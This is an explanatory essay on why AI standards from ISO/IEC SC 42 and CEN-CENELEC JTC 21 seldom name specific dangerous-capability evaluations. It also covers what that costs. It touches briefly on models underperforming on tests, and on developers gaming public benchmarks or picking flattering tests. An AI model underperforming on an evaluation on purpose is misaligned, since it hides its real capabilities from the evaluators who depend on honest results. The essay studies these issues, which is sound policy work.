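# Why AI standards avoid naming specific evaluations and what that costs

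## What a standard is and what naming an evaluation means

AI standards are documents, agreed by committees of experts, that set out how organisations should build, manage and test AI systems. Most call for organisations to test their systems and manage the risks, but few specify which test to run or what result is good enough, though nothing bars them from doing so. This omission matters to anyone who hopes a standard will make developers check their models for the most serious dangers, such as help with a biological attack.

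### Who writes them

A standards body writes standards by consensus. The two best-known international ones are ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. Their members are national bodies, such as ANSI for the United States. ISO and IEC share a committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee 42 (SC 42) handles AI. According to ISO, SC 42 dates from 2017 and ANSI is its secretariat. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the subcommittee had published 40 documents and had 61 projects under way by September 2025, with 49 national bodies participating, 26 observing, and more than 800 experts involved. Outside organisations can contribute but not vote. They include the European Commission, Consumers International and MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, so some of the people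 who build tests can already contribute to AI standards.

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Danish national body is its secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. The participants come from more than 20 countries and represent large and small businesses, researchers, consumers and campaign groups, according to a committee presentation in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). Many of them had never drafted a standard. European Commission officials attend the meetings and comment on whether the drafts fit the law, but they do not write the text.

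### How a committee agrees

ISO and IEC set out their procedures in the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*. A single edition for both organisations came into force on 5 October 2026, as ISO (2026) had announced in May. This edition defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests" (ISO/IEC, 2026), which requires less than unanimity. The committee's leadership decides whether an objection counts as sustained opposition. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they need not succeed. The Directives state that sustained opposition is not a veto.

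A working group writes a draft, and the committee comments on it, often through several rounds. The draft then goes to national bodies for formal ballots, in which each country has one vote. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes of participating members are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Abstentions and "no" votes without technical comments are not counted.

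The quarter rule is harder to satisfy than the two-thirds rule. Suppose that only SC 42's 49 participating members vote and none abstains. Thirty-three votes in favour would satisfy the two-thirds rule, but 13 against would defeat the draft, since 13 is more than a quarter of 49. The draft therefore passes at 37 to 12 and fails at 36 to 13. This gives drafters a reason to choose wording that fewer than 13 countries will reject.

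In effect, a full International Standard needs three-quarters of the votes, not two-thirds. A committee can also choose a lighter type of document, to which this threshold doesn't apply.

### What the documents can require

The key word in any standard is "shall", which marks a requirement that anyone claiming to conform must meet. "Should" marks a recommendation, which an organisation can ignore and still conform. The rulebook uses both words. A country that finds a draft unacceptable *shall* vote against it and give technical reasons, and its vote isn't counted if it gives none. A review of a proposal for new work *should* take no more than two weeks, but there is no penalty for taking longer.

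Requirements also differ in what they govern. A design requirement specifies how a thing is built ("a plug shall have three pins"). A performance requirement specifies what the thing must achieve, which is normally shown by a test ("the plug shall carry 13 amperes without overheating"). A process requirement specifies what an organisation must do, decide or write down ("the manufacturer shall keep records of every batch of plugs"). ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard, consists mainly of process requirements, which makes it a management-system standard.

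SC 42 publishes three main types of document:

- An International Standard is the full product, and normally contains requirements.
- A Technical Specification may contain requirements too, but ISO/IEC reserve it for subjects still under development and for drafts that failed to become International Standards. It needs only the two-thirds majority. Committees may even publish competing specifications with different technical solutions, so long as none conflicts with an existing International Standard.
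- A Technical Report contains no requirements or recommendations at all. One of SC 42's, TR 24030, collects more than 185 examples of AI in use.

The catalogue of BSI, the British national standards body, lists two Technical Specifications close to this subject: TS 6254:2025, on explainability and interpretability, and TS 42119-2:2025, an overview of testing AI systems. A Technical Specification is the natural starting point for a test method that experts have not yet agreed on.

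All of these documents are voluntary. A company can ignore ISO/IEC 42001 unless a customer writes it into a contract or a law refers to it.

In the EU, a harmonised standard is written by a European standards body at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, it carries a presumption of conformity, meaning the law assumes that whoever follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Authorities can still challenge a company that follows the standard, but they must prove that it doesn't meet those requirements.

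The citation matters because the standards bodies could in theory adopt texts that are "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong", as Smith writes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*. The first AI standard to be cited was EN 18286, on quality management, in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It supports the AI Act, which already applies in part and takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025). The harmonised standards now in preparation cover what the Act calls high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. General-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots, have a separate code of practice.

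### Two kinds of evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can carry out a severe harm, such as a biological or cyber attack, or seriously help someone do so. For example, evaluators might ask two groups of people with no training in biology to plan the same laboratory work with a harmless microbe, one group using the model and the other using only a search engine. If the group with the model does much better, the model gives real help to beginners.

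An interpretability check examines a model's internal workings, not only its outputs. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation. Researchers can record those numbers while the model gives answers they know to be false, look for a pattern that is absent when the answers are true, and then check for that pattern in new conversations.

A standard could ask for either kind of examination in very loose or very exact terms.

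### Six degrees of specificity

The table lists illustrative clauses about biological misuse, from the loosest wording to the most exact. The annexes and question set in them are fictional.

| Degree | What the clause asks for | Sample clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess risk | "The organisation shall assess the risks that its AI system poses." |
| 2 | Assess a named risk | "The organisation shall assess the risk that its model helps someone make a biological weapon." |
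| 3 | Use a named kind of method | "The organisation shall assess this risk by expert red-teaming." |
| 4 | Follow a named test protocol | "The organisation shall run the beginners' trial in Annex B, with at least 50 people in each group and two independent graders." |
| 5 | Use a named dataset and version | "The organisation shall test the model on the Example Biology Questions, version 2.1, by the procedure in Annex C." |
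| 6 | Reach a stated pass mark | "Under the procedure in Annex C, the model shall answer no more than 20% of the Example Biology Questions, version 2.1, correctly." |

Red-teaming, at degree 3, means people deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a system. One company might hire two biologists for an afternoon and another thirty for a month. Both could claim to conform, but nobody could compare their results. At degree 4, the standard supplies a test method, a written procedure that different laboratories can follow to get comparable results. From here on, "naming an evaluation" means writing a clause at degree 4, 5 or 6.

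A committee can write the procedure into the standard or cite another document that contains it. Such a citation, called a normative reference, makes the other document's content part of the standard's requirements.

Only degree 6 sets a requirement for the model itself. Under a degree 4 clause, a company could run the trial, find that its model is very good at teaching people how to poison others, file the result and still conform to that clause, though another clause might require it to act. The pass mark in the sample is a maximum, whereas most product standards set a minimum. A model can score below a maximum because it is safe or because it underperformed in the trial, so a low score needs more explanation than a high one.

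Some real clauses look more specific than they are. A standard may tell an organisation to set its own acceptance criteria before testing, but the organisation then chooses the pass mark, so the clause belongs at degree 3 or below. A requirement such as "the system shall be 95% accurate" means little unless the task and the data are also specified. A test that appears only in a note, or after the word "should", is advice, so a company can skip it and still claim conformity.

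### Three meanings of neutrality

People who defend the looser degrees often say that standards should be technology-neutral, meaning that their wording should not favour any technique, product or supplier. The term has more than one meaning, and a clause can be neutral in one sense but not another.

A technique-neutral standard lets engineers choose how to meet its requirements. It can require a certain result from a model, whatever the architecture, but not one particular way of reading a neural network's internal numbers, because that requirement would not apply to systems that work differently. The ISO/IEC drafting rules similarly include a general preference for performance requirements over design requirements.

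Neutrality between suppliers is about money and market power. If a standard requires a test that only one company sells, every organisation that wants to conform must buy from that company. A standard can name a free public test with open instructions without creating this problem.

Neutrality across time means that the wording still makes sense after the technology has changed. The free public test may do badly here, because its questions can leak into the data developers use to train new models, or models may improve until they all get nearly full marks. The instruction "assess the risks" will never go out of date, but it doesn't specify any steps to follow.

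A neutrality objection to naming a test could be about suppliers, techniques or time. A committee can address an objection about suppliers by choosing an open test, and one about techniques by testing what a model does rather than how it is built. An objection about time is harder to address, because the solution depends on how quickly the committee can replace a test that has stopped working.

Most AI standards stay at degree 3 or below. Why do standards writers stop there? Is what they gain worth what regulators, customers and the public lose when no standard specifies which dangerous capabilities to test for, how to test for them, and what result is too dangerous to accept?

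## Drafting rules that favour performance and demand verifiability

Part of the answer is in the drafting rules, which ISO and IEC set out in the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2*, the companion to the committee procedures in Part 1. The latest edition dates from May (ISO/IEC, 2021), and the 2026 procedures reproduced by Japan's standards organisations (JISC/JSA, 2026) still cite it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Guidance for drafting normative documents* (2026) describes the Directives' provisions on checking conformity as mandatory for everyone who develops ISO and IEC standards. The 2018 edition of Part 2 has nearly the same wording on the points that matter here, so the rules were not written with chatbots in mind.

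### Performance before design

Under clause 5.4, drafters must write performance requirements instead of design requirements "whenever possible". In ISO/IEC's example, "The table shall have four wooden legs" is a design requirement, while the performance version sets out the stability and strength tests that the table must pass. A table with three steel legs would be acceptable if it passed those tests. ISO/IEC prefer performance requirements because they leave "maximum freedom for technical development" and make a standard less likely to distort the market by holding back new solutions.

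Clause 5.4 also says drafters should usually call for tests on the finished product rather than set rules for how it is made. There are exceptions, such as hot rolling and extrusion. For pressure vessels, an inspector may even need to watch the manufacturing, because a bad weld can be hard to find in a finished tank and a burst test destroys the tank.

The preference comes with a warning that performance testing can be "complicated, costly and lengthy". Counting a table's legs is quick, but measuring its strength takes equipment and time. For a language model the difference can be much larger. The trial in the degree 4 sample clause has two groups of 50 beginners. If each beginner works for ten days, the trial takes 1,000 person-days, not including grading.

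International trade law contains the same preference. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade is meant to stop countries from using product rules to keep out imports. A country that required fire doors to be made of local oak would shut out foreign steel doors that resist fire just as well. Article 2.8 therefore requires governments to specify product requirements "in terms of performance rather than design or descriptive characteristics" wherever appropriate. That article covers mandatory regulations, and the Agreement's Code of Good Practice has an almost identical rule for voluntary standards. Article 4.1, which Du discusses in *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, requires governments to ensure that their central standards bodies comply with the Code and to take reasonable measures to ensure that local and private bodies do too.

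The trade rule is no reason to leave out a test. A performance requirement for a fire door, for example, means very little until someone specifies the fire it must withstand. The Agreement also covers products, not services, so it may not apply to a model that customers use over the internet.

### Only what someone can check

Clause 5.5 limits a standard to requirements that someone can verify objectively. ISO/IEC forbid phrases such as "sufficiently strong" because a manufacturer and a customer could disagree in good faith about whether a product meets them. They would have much less to argue about if the requirement were "The shelf shall hold 40 kg for 24 hours".

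Drafters also may not specify a product's stability, reliability or lifetime unless a known test method can verify the claim "in a reasonably short time", a period ISO/IEC don't define. A committee could require a lamp to last 50 years only if a quicker test existed, such as running it very hot for a few weeks. A manufacturer's guarantee can't replace the test, because it is a commercial promise rather than a measurement.

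Some products are so complicated that no committee could list everything they must achieve. For these, clause 5.9 allows a standard to require a list of performance data from the supplier instead. A standard for refrigerators, for example, could require each maker to state how much electricity its model uses, without setting a limit. The standard would still have to specify how to measure and state the figure, so that buyers could compare models. ISO/IEC do not accept a list of data in place of requirements on health and safety.

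### Room for tests

None of these rules prevents a committee from naming a test, and the preference for testing finished products encourages it. Clause 18 of Part 2 explains how to write test methods, including apparatus, alternative methods, how to choose between methods of different accuracy, and what belongs in the test report. Clause 6.5 lets a committee attach material that won't fit on the page, and ISO/IEC's examples include data sets and code. A committee could therefore attach a set of biology questions to its standard and require developers to use it, which would be a degree 5 clause.

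Other drafting rules limit which outside documents and trade names a standard can mention, and a test method that suits several types of product should have its own document. But a committee that has agreed on a test can still include it in a standard.

The difficulty comes when the committee has not agreed on one.

### How a weapons clause turns into a records clause

Suppose a member of an AI committee that follows the real drafting rules proposes this requirement: "The model shall not give serious help with making a biological weapon."

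The proposal does well under clause 5.4 because it concerns what the model does and leaves the method to the developer. The developer could filter the training data, train the model to refuse, or block dangerous requests before they reach the model. A proposal that "the training data shall contain no papers on virology" would have been a design requirement, like the four wooden legs.

The proposal doesn't meet clause 5.5, because "serious help" is as subjective as "sufficiently strong". The member rewrites the requirement: "In the trial in Annex B, beginners who use the model shall complete no more than 5% more steps than beginners who use a search engine." This version is objectively verifiable, and it can go into the standard if the committee can agree on the trial and the figure.

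Suppose the committee can't agree. One expert thinks the harmless microbe in the trial is a poor stand-in for a dangerous one. Another is less worried about beginners than about people with a biology degree. A third wants to know where the 5% came from. Time is also a problem, because "shall not" covers everything the model will ever do for any user. That resembles a claim about reliability. Nobody on the committee knows a quick test for it, and the developer's assurance that the model is safe doesn't count.

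The member could instead use clause 5.9 and ask developers only to state how their models scored, with no limit on the score. But a list of data can't replace a health and safety requirement, and biological weapons are clearly a health and safety matter. The standard would also have to specify how to measure the score, which the experts have just failed to agree on.

As another fallback, Clause 5.4 allows drafters to name a particular material or product where it is impossible to work out the necessary performance. They should then add "or any other material or product proved to be equally suitable". The committee might try this with a safety filter, but a developer would need a test that compares the two filters to prove that a different one is equally suitable.

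So the committee writes a requirement for the developer's conduct instead: "The developer shall test the model for help with biological weapons before release and keep the results." An auditor can verify this in an afternoon by asking for the file, checking the dates and talking to whoever ran the test. The experts don't need to agree on what makes a good test. Clause 5.4 only "usually" discourages process requirements, and its exceptions show that drafters can use them where testing the product is not enough.

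The last change comes from the standard's scope. A standard for every organisation that uses AI also covers a supermarket that uses it to predict banana sales, and the supermarket's representatives see no reason to test for biological weapons. The committee replaces the reference to biological weapons with whatever risks each organisation identifies, then shortens the sentence to "The organisation shall define and document test procedures", which few countries would vote against.

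The standard in this example drops the product requirement because nobody can verify it, and keeps the process requirement because any auditor can verify it. As a result, the auditor checks the developer's files instead of how the model behaves.

The rules make this outcome easy but don't require it. The committee could have spent two years improving the trial, or published it as a Technical Specification while the arguments went on. It is also free to drop the subject, because under clause 5.2 a standard need not cover every characteristic of a product. Clause 5.4 warns drafters against leaving out important features, but only against doing so "inadvertently", so the warning doesn't apply to a committee that drops the weapons clause on purpose.

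### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 contains a real version of the final clause. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is an identical adoption of that standard. Control A.6.2.4 requires an organisation to choose "verification and validation measures" for its AI system, document them, and set criteria for when and how to apply them. Verification usually means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does the job its users need. The control doesn't specify any measures or criteria.

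Even this control is optional in a sense. It comes from a list in Annex A, and an organisation can leave out controls on the list if it justifies the omission in a statement of applicability. One acceptable justification is that its own risk assessment found the control unnecessary.

Other clauses also leave the choices to the organisation. Clause 6.1.1 requires it to set criteria for distinguishing acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and clause 9.1 requires it to determine what to measure, when and by which methods. The standard's only normative reference, ISO/IEC 22989, covers concepts and terminology, so it does not supply a test either.

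Annex B of the standard has more detail, but as guidance. It suggests that organisations think about test data, release criteria and acceptable error rates. It also describes how an organisation might choose a metric called the F1 score and then set the value its system must reach. The F1 score combines two kinds of mistake, false alarms and misses:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

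A filter that catches 80 out of 100 dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 20 harmless ones would have an F1 score of 160 ÷ 200, or 0.8. The formula gives a missed request for help with a weapon the same weight as a blocked homework question, which makes it a strange choice for this job. The guidance tells organisations to consider the impact of each kind of mistake, and an auditor could ask a developer to explain its reasoning, but the standard provides no figure to compare with the developer's target. If a system fails the criteria that its own developer set, the guidance is that the developer "should reconsider or manage the deficiencies", which does not forbid releasing it.

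The standard does put some pressure on a developer of dangerous models. Its impact assessment must cover "foreseeable misuse", and a developer would struggle to explain to a competent auditor why it had never considered weapons. The risk assessment process must also be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated. This helps the developer compare this year's model with last year's, but it doesn't help a customer compare two developers, because each can design a different process.

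The drafting rule in Clause 5.5 cannot fully explain this vagueness, because ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't follow it very strictly. The standard requires top management to have an AI policy that is "appropriate to the purpose of the organization", and "appropriate" is no easier to verify than "sufficiently strong". Since the committee accepted a subjective word there, it could also have accepted "serious help".

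Another cause is the template that ISO/IEC 42001 shares with ISO's other management-system standards, on subjects such as quality and security. The template sets their clause numbers, titles and core text. Because it has to suit all of these subjects, it can't contain tests for any one of them. It can still name a particular concern, as clause 4.1 does by requiring every organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue.

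### What legal scholars say about neutral rules

Lawyers have argued for decades about whether laws should mention particular technologies or stay neutral. Reed (2007) points out in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* that they don't always mean the same thing by neutrality. The main argument for neutral laws is that they last longer. The US Copyright Act of 1976 protects works in any medium "now known or later developed", so that Congress would not have to amend it for every new medium. Neutral wording is also meant to treat old and new technologies equally.

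In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues more broadly against rules for specific technologies. Lawmakers can't gather enough information to predict where a technology is going. The biggest companies tend to shape the rules because they have the most to gain from doing so. Agencies put off updating rules because the procedures for changing them are so burdensome. Dickinson would rather rely on general law, such as the law of fraud and compensation for harm, and let judges apply it to new technologies case by case.

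General wording can leave people unsure what the law requires. In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, Koops (2006) describes a trade-off between making a law abstract enough to last and making it concrete enough for people to know what it requires of them. Small companies may suffer most from abstraction. According to *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015), they can easily follow an instruction to install a certain component, but may have to guess which technology would achieve a required result. Some regulations deal with this by giving examples of technologies that comply, without making them compulsory.

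Brad Greenberg, a copyright scholar, has gone further and argued that neutrality defeats its own aims. Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, summarises his four objections:

- *Prediction.* Lawmakers can't foresee what it will cost to apply an old rule to a new invention. They are like a farmer who can imagine a sharper plough but not a combustion engine.
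- *Penumbra.* Broad wording has blurry edges, and people spend years in court over them, because lawmakers assume that a neutral law never needs updating.
- *Perspective.* The result depends on how a judge looks at the technology. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying, but courts found different grounds for liability, partly because the systems had different designs.
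- *Pretense.* A rule that extends old rights to new technologies can protect established businesses from newcomers while appearing to favour nobody.

Greenberg proposes a copyright law with defined categories of technology, which an expert agency would help keep up to date. Linford agrees with much of Greenberg's criticism but doubts this solution. Several narrow categories would have several unclear boundaries instead of one, and copyright owners might not know whether they had any rights until the agency acted. Linford also thinks the word "pretense" is unfair, since Congress deliberately applied the same rules to old and new technologies.

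Dickinson worries that established companies will capture specific rules, while Greenberg worries that they benefit from neutral ones. AI standards give some support to both concerns. A large developer could push for a test that its own models pass easily. If the standard doesn't specify a test, a large developer can afford a team to design one and defend it to auditors, while a small developer has to guess what will satisfy them.

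This debate applies only partly to AI standards. Scholars who defend technology neutrality mainly object to laws that single out particular inventions, and a test of what a model does singles out none. The argument about predicting the future does apply, since a committee can't be sure that today's test will suit next year's models.

Dickinson's alternative also depends on judges, and standards have no close equivalent. A court publishes its reasons when it decides what a vague law means, and later courts can build on them. When an auditor accepts a developer's test procedures under ISO/IEC 42001, the reasoning normally stays between the two of them, and the next auditor is free to decide differently. The standard's wording can therefore remain just as vague after ten years. Courts also usually award compensation only after the harm has happened, which is a poor way to deal with a biological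 attack.

Greenberg's penumbra objection may be the most relevant to "define and document test procedures". That wording will never look out of date, so no committee will feel any urgency to replace it.

Koops lists several factors in choosing between abstract and concrete rules, including how turbulent the technology is and how urgently people need certainty. For dangerous capabilities in AI, these two factors conflict. The technology changes quickly, which favours abstract rules, but the possible harm is severe enough that developers and regulators need to know now what counts as an adequate test, which favours concrete ones. For such cases, Koops proposes using both, with abstract rules at the top, concrete rules beneath them, and a regular review of whether the concrete rules still work.

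## Rules on citing outside tests and fairness to vendors

A committee that wants a concrete rule about dangerous capabilities needs a concrete test, and it will probably have to use an outside one, because companies, universities, non-profits and government institutes write most AI evaluations. Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives restricts which of these organizations' documents a standard can cite as requirements.

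### Conditions for an outside document

Clause 10.2 deals with normative references. ISO and IEC want committees to look first among their own documents. If nothing there is suitable, a committee can cite a document from another organisation, provided that:

- the committee recognises the document as widely accepted and authoritative;
- the publisher agrees to the citation;
- the publisher promises to tell the committee about planned revisions and what they will change;
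- users can get the document, and a licence for any patent they need to follow it, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms;
- the document is publicly available, whether free or for sale.

Most of these conditions protect the companies that will have to comply. If a standard requires toymakers to test their paint by a certain laboratory's method, they need to be able to obtain the method, afford it and find out when it changes.

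The condition about acceptance and authority is the vaguest. ISO/IEC don't specify how many people must use a test or for how long, so the committee decides. Members who dislike a test can argue that it isn't widely accepted, and their own dislike is some evidence that they're right. The condition also favours older tests, since a test for a newly discovered danger has had no time to gain wide acceptance.

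A committee can avoid all of these conditions by listing a test in the bibliography. The committee then appears well informed about evaluations, but its standard doesn't require any.

In their 2026 procedures, ISO and IEC have "no objection in principle" to a standard that requires the use of a patented invention, if exceptional technical reasons justify it. The patent holder must declare itself willing to negotiate licences worldwide on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Without that declaration, ISO and IEC publish the standard only if their governing boards authorise it. If companies later can't get a licence on such terms, the standard goes back to the committee. ISO and IEC therefore accept that a standard may send business to a single company, as long as that company doesn't turn customers away or charge whatever it likes.

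### Fixed and moving references

The committee must also decide which version of a test it means. A dated reference, under clause 10.5, names one edition, such as version 2.1 of the fictional Example Biology Questions. An undated reference, under clause 10.4, leaves out the version and always means the latest one. A committee can use an undated reference only for a complete document, and only if it can accept all future changes. A reference to one table or clause must be dated, because the numbering may change in the next edition.

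An undated reference would let a test's publisher replace leaked questions without another vote on the AI standard, but it would also give the publisher control over how strict the standard is. Suppose the standard allows a model to answer no more than 20% of the questions correctly. A model that scores 30% fails. The publisher could then swap some easy questions for hard ones without a vote by the countries that spent a year arguing about the 20% limit. The same model would now score 15% and pass, although it is exactly as dangerous as before.

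A dated reference keeps the meaning of a pass mark stable. That gives a committee that sets a pass mark a strong reason to use a dated reference, even though it must then amend the standard whenever it wants new questions.

Many AI tests exist only online, and ISO/IEC expect an online reference to stay valid for the expected life of the standard. This is hard for a small research group to guarantee, because the student who maintains a benchmark may graduate, join an AI company and stop responding to questions about it.

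### Trade names

Under Clause 31, drafters should describe a product instead of using its trade name, writing "polytetrafluoroethylene" rather than "Teflon", for example. If they know of only one suitable product on the market, they can name it, but they must add a footnote explaining that ISO and IEC do not endorse it and that users may choose equivalent products "if they can be shown to lead to the same results". The clause also makes an exception for reasons of public interest or public safety, and there is a good case for applying it to a test of whether an AI model helps users make biological weapons.

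The footnote works well for chemicals because a laboratory can compare two brands of acid in an afternoon. To show that two AI evaluations are equivalent, someone would have to run both on the same models and check that the results agree on which models are dangerous. If the results agree for nine models out of ten, people will still argue about the remaining one.

### Four evaluations against the rules

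Four real evaluations show how the rules would work in practice:

- WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company, created it with academic researchers, and anyone can download it.
- AILuminate, from the consortium MLCommons, measures how chatbots respond to hazardous prompts. Developers can practise on some prompts, but MLCommons keeps the official ones hidden.
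- The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models with private questions and tasks.
- Irregular, a security company, tests models' hacking skills for AI developers under contract.

The table is a rough assessment, since only a committee can decide whether a test is widely accepted and only its owners can agree to a citation.

| Condition | WMDP | AILuminate's hidden prompts | The institute's private tests | Irregular's service |
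|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance and authority | Arguable; many researchers use it | Arguable; a broad consortium supports it | Strong on authority, but few outsiders can judge the tests | Arguable; large developers have hired the company |
| Publisher's consent | Probably easy | Possible | Possible, if the government agrees | Likely, since a citation brings customers |
| Notice of revisions | Needs a maintainer who will promise it | Realistic for a permanent organisation | Possible, but a detailed notice could reveal the tests | Possible |
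| Fair terms | Free to download | Depends on the terms for official testing | Unclear, since the institute chooses which models to test | The company would have to serve every developer on fair terms |
| Public availability | Yes | No | No | No; a service isn't a document |
| Trade name | Little difficulty | Little difficulty | None | Needs the footnote or the public safety exception |

Only WMDP has a good chance of meeting every condition. Its questions are public, which also lets developers train their models on them. The owners of the other three tests keep their material private partly to prevent this. The rule on public availability therefore pushes a committee towards the tests that are easiest to game.

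The rule still makes sense because no company can reliably meet a requirement it can't read. A developer that failed a secret test couldn't find out whether a question it missed was dangerous, ambiguous or simply wrong, and customers couldn't verify that a developer had passed.

### A public method with secret questions

Schools handle a similar problem by publishing the syllabus, the exam format and the grading rules, but not this year's questions. An evaluator could likewise keep its questions secret and publish a description of its method, including who writes the questions, how many there are, which subjects they cover, how graders mark the answers and how often new questions replace old ones. A standard could cite that description because anyone could read it. This would be a degree 4 clause, since it names a procedure but no dataset.

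The committee would still have to decide who holds the questions. Under the neutrality principle in Part 2, a manufacturer, a customer or an independent body should each be able to check conformity. But a developer can't test its own model with questions it must not see. It could follow the public method and write its own questions, though these might be easier than someone else's.

One remedy is to run each new set of questions on the same few reference models. If those models average 40% on one set and 50% on another, the second set is probably easier, and the evaluators can raise its pass mark. But somebody would have to keep the reference models unchanged and available for years, and results from a few models are only a rough guide to how hard the questions are for others.

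ISO and IEC already have a way to give a single organisation a job that a standard depends on. The International ISBN Agency, for example, oversees the numbering system for books. Such an organisation is called a registration authority, and ISO/IEC openly describe its position as a "de facto monopoly". Their policy tries to keep the monopoly fair:

- The committee publishes its selection criteria, with the weight of each, and invites applications from as broad a market as possible.
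- Applicants must show that they have the staff, facilities and money to do the work.
- The chosen organisation can charge fees only if a governing board approves, and the fees can only recover its costs.
- It signs an agreement with ISO or IEC and reports to the committee every year.
- The standard does not name the organisation. It gives a link to an ISO or IEC web page that does.

To let a registration authority hold secret test questions, a committee would have to persuade ISO's and IEC's management boards to extend the registration authority policy or write a similar one for testing. The current policy covers bodies that assign unique identifiers, such as book numbers, and grading a model for dangerous capabilities takes much more judgement. The neutrality principle could also be an obstacle if only one body could carry out the test. Still, the policy shows that standards bodies can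 accept a single provider when they control how it is appointed and what it charges.

### Bringing the test into the standard

A committee can avoid the need for a reference by attaching the questions to the standard as an electronic supplement under clause 6.5, but it would still need the owner's permission. ISO/IEC own the copyright in their standards, and they expect the owner of existing material to let them reproduce and circulate it. Their national members can also republish the standard. A university might be happy with this, but a company that sells access to its questions would be giving away its product. Attaching the questions also fixes their version and makes them public, as a dated reference would.

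An outside organisation can also offer its whole test document as a standard. According to ISO, a single adoption process has, since October 2026, replaced the fast-track route and JTC 1's route for converting publicly available specifications. A committee secretariat, a participating country or certain partner organisations can propose a document for adoption if its owner consents.

The owner can also apply to become an ISO/IEC Recognized Submitter. MLCommons, for instance, could apply to SC 42. It would need support from two-thirds of the participating members who vote, and it would normally have to submit its first document within six months. The committee would then vote on whether to start adopting the document, which would face the same ballot of national bodies as any other draft.

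An adopted document must follow the rules on patents, copyright, trade names and neutral conformity checks. ISO/IEC recommend the rest of Part 2 but don't require it, so an outside test could keep wording that an ordinary committee draft would have to change. If technical comments from the ballot require immediate changes, the adoption stops, but the document can continue through the normal drafting process unless its owner has ruled this out.

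When the market need is urgent, a committee can instead publish an outside organisation's document as a Publicly Available Specification, a lighter type of document that may contain requirements. Committees can publish competing specifications on the same subject, so SC 42 could publish two rival test methods without choosing between them. Neither route helps when a test's questions must stay secret, because both end in publication.

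### The fairness argument

Even if an owner met every condition, committee members could object that its competitors would suffer. The World Trade Organization's committee on technical barriers to trade has set out principles for making international standards, which the Chinese guide *世界贸易组织(WTO)对标准化有哪些要求?* reproduces. One is that the process should not favour the interests of "a particular supplier/s, country/ies or region/s". ISO/IEC apply similar principles to the content of standards, which should not distort the global market or harm fair competition.

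Naming one supplier's test in a standard could give that supplier an advantage over its competitors and less reason to improve the test. Suppose 200 developers want to conform to the standard, and the supplier charges $100,000 to test a model. If each developer tests one model a year, the supplier receives $20 million a year. Other suppliers may have better tests, but developers would have to buy them in addition to the named one.

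A large AI developer could gain even more by getting its own test into a standard. It would already know that its models pass, and it may have spent months adjusting them until they did, while its competitors would have had no such preparation. The developer would also have shaped what counts as dangerous. A company whose models refuse most dangerous requests might prefer a test that counts refusals, while a company with weaker safeguards might prefer one that measures only what a model knows.

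Cost can have the same effect. A trial with 100 beginners is a minor expense for a company that spends billions on computing, but it could use up a small start-up's entire budget. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) note that powerful companies may push for complex standards because these make it harder for competitors to enter a market. Companies can also influence a standard by funding the research behind it or placing people on the committee, and large companies do take part in committees such as JTC 21.

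Countries compete over tests too. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, has called benchmarks "both technical tools and diplomatic levers" and warned that a benchmarking system led by China could put American companies at a disadvantage. A Chinese delegate could reasonably have the same worry about a standard that cites a British government test.

These are good reasons not to name a commercial service without conditions, but they apply less strongly to a free test that anyone can run. The creators of free tests have their own interests too. Scale AI, for example, helped create WMDP and sells training data to AI developers. The committee can still at least read the questions and look for signs of bias.

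### Who benefits when a standard names no test

If a standard names no test, each developer chooses its own. Abdu and Jacobs point out that the companies that build and sell AI also play a leading part in designing and promoting its evaluations. A good result can serve both as an advertisement and as evidence that the government need not step in. New benchmarks appear constantly, with little agreement about which suit which purpose, so evaluations "can be chosen strategically".

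The freedom to choose can matter a great deal. Suppose ten rough tests exist for biological misuse, and a dangerous model has a 30% chance of looking safe on each of them. If the standard names one test, the model has a 30% chance of passing. If the developer can run all ten and report only the most flattering result, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one makes the model look safe is

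1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97, or 97%.

Real tests overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still be above 30% unless the tests always gave the same result. A requirement to "define and document test procedures" doesn't clearly oblige the developer to mention the other nine, though a good auditor might ask about them.

Large developers gain the most from being free to choose their own tests, because a small company may have money for only one. A standard that names no test can therefore favour established companies, just as naming one can. But a committee has to name a test in a draft, where competitors and national bodies can see the choice and object, while a developer that picks its own test may never have to explain the choice to anyone except its auditor.

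Abdu and Jacobs don't measure how often developers pick tests because they are easy. Their evidence comes mainly from company websites, policy documents and testimony, which show how companies talk about evaluations. It establishes that companies have the opportunity and a motive to pick easy tests.

They are also suspicious of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who told the US Senate that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" and needed funding. They treat this as an argument for delaying regulation. A more charitable reading is that he wanted better tests so that strict standards would be meaningful. Either way, developers keep choosing their own tests while better ones are being developed.

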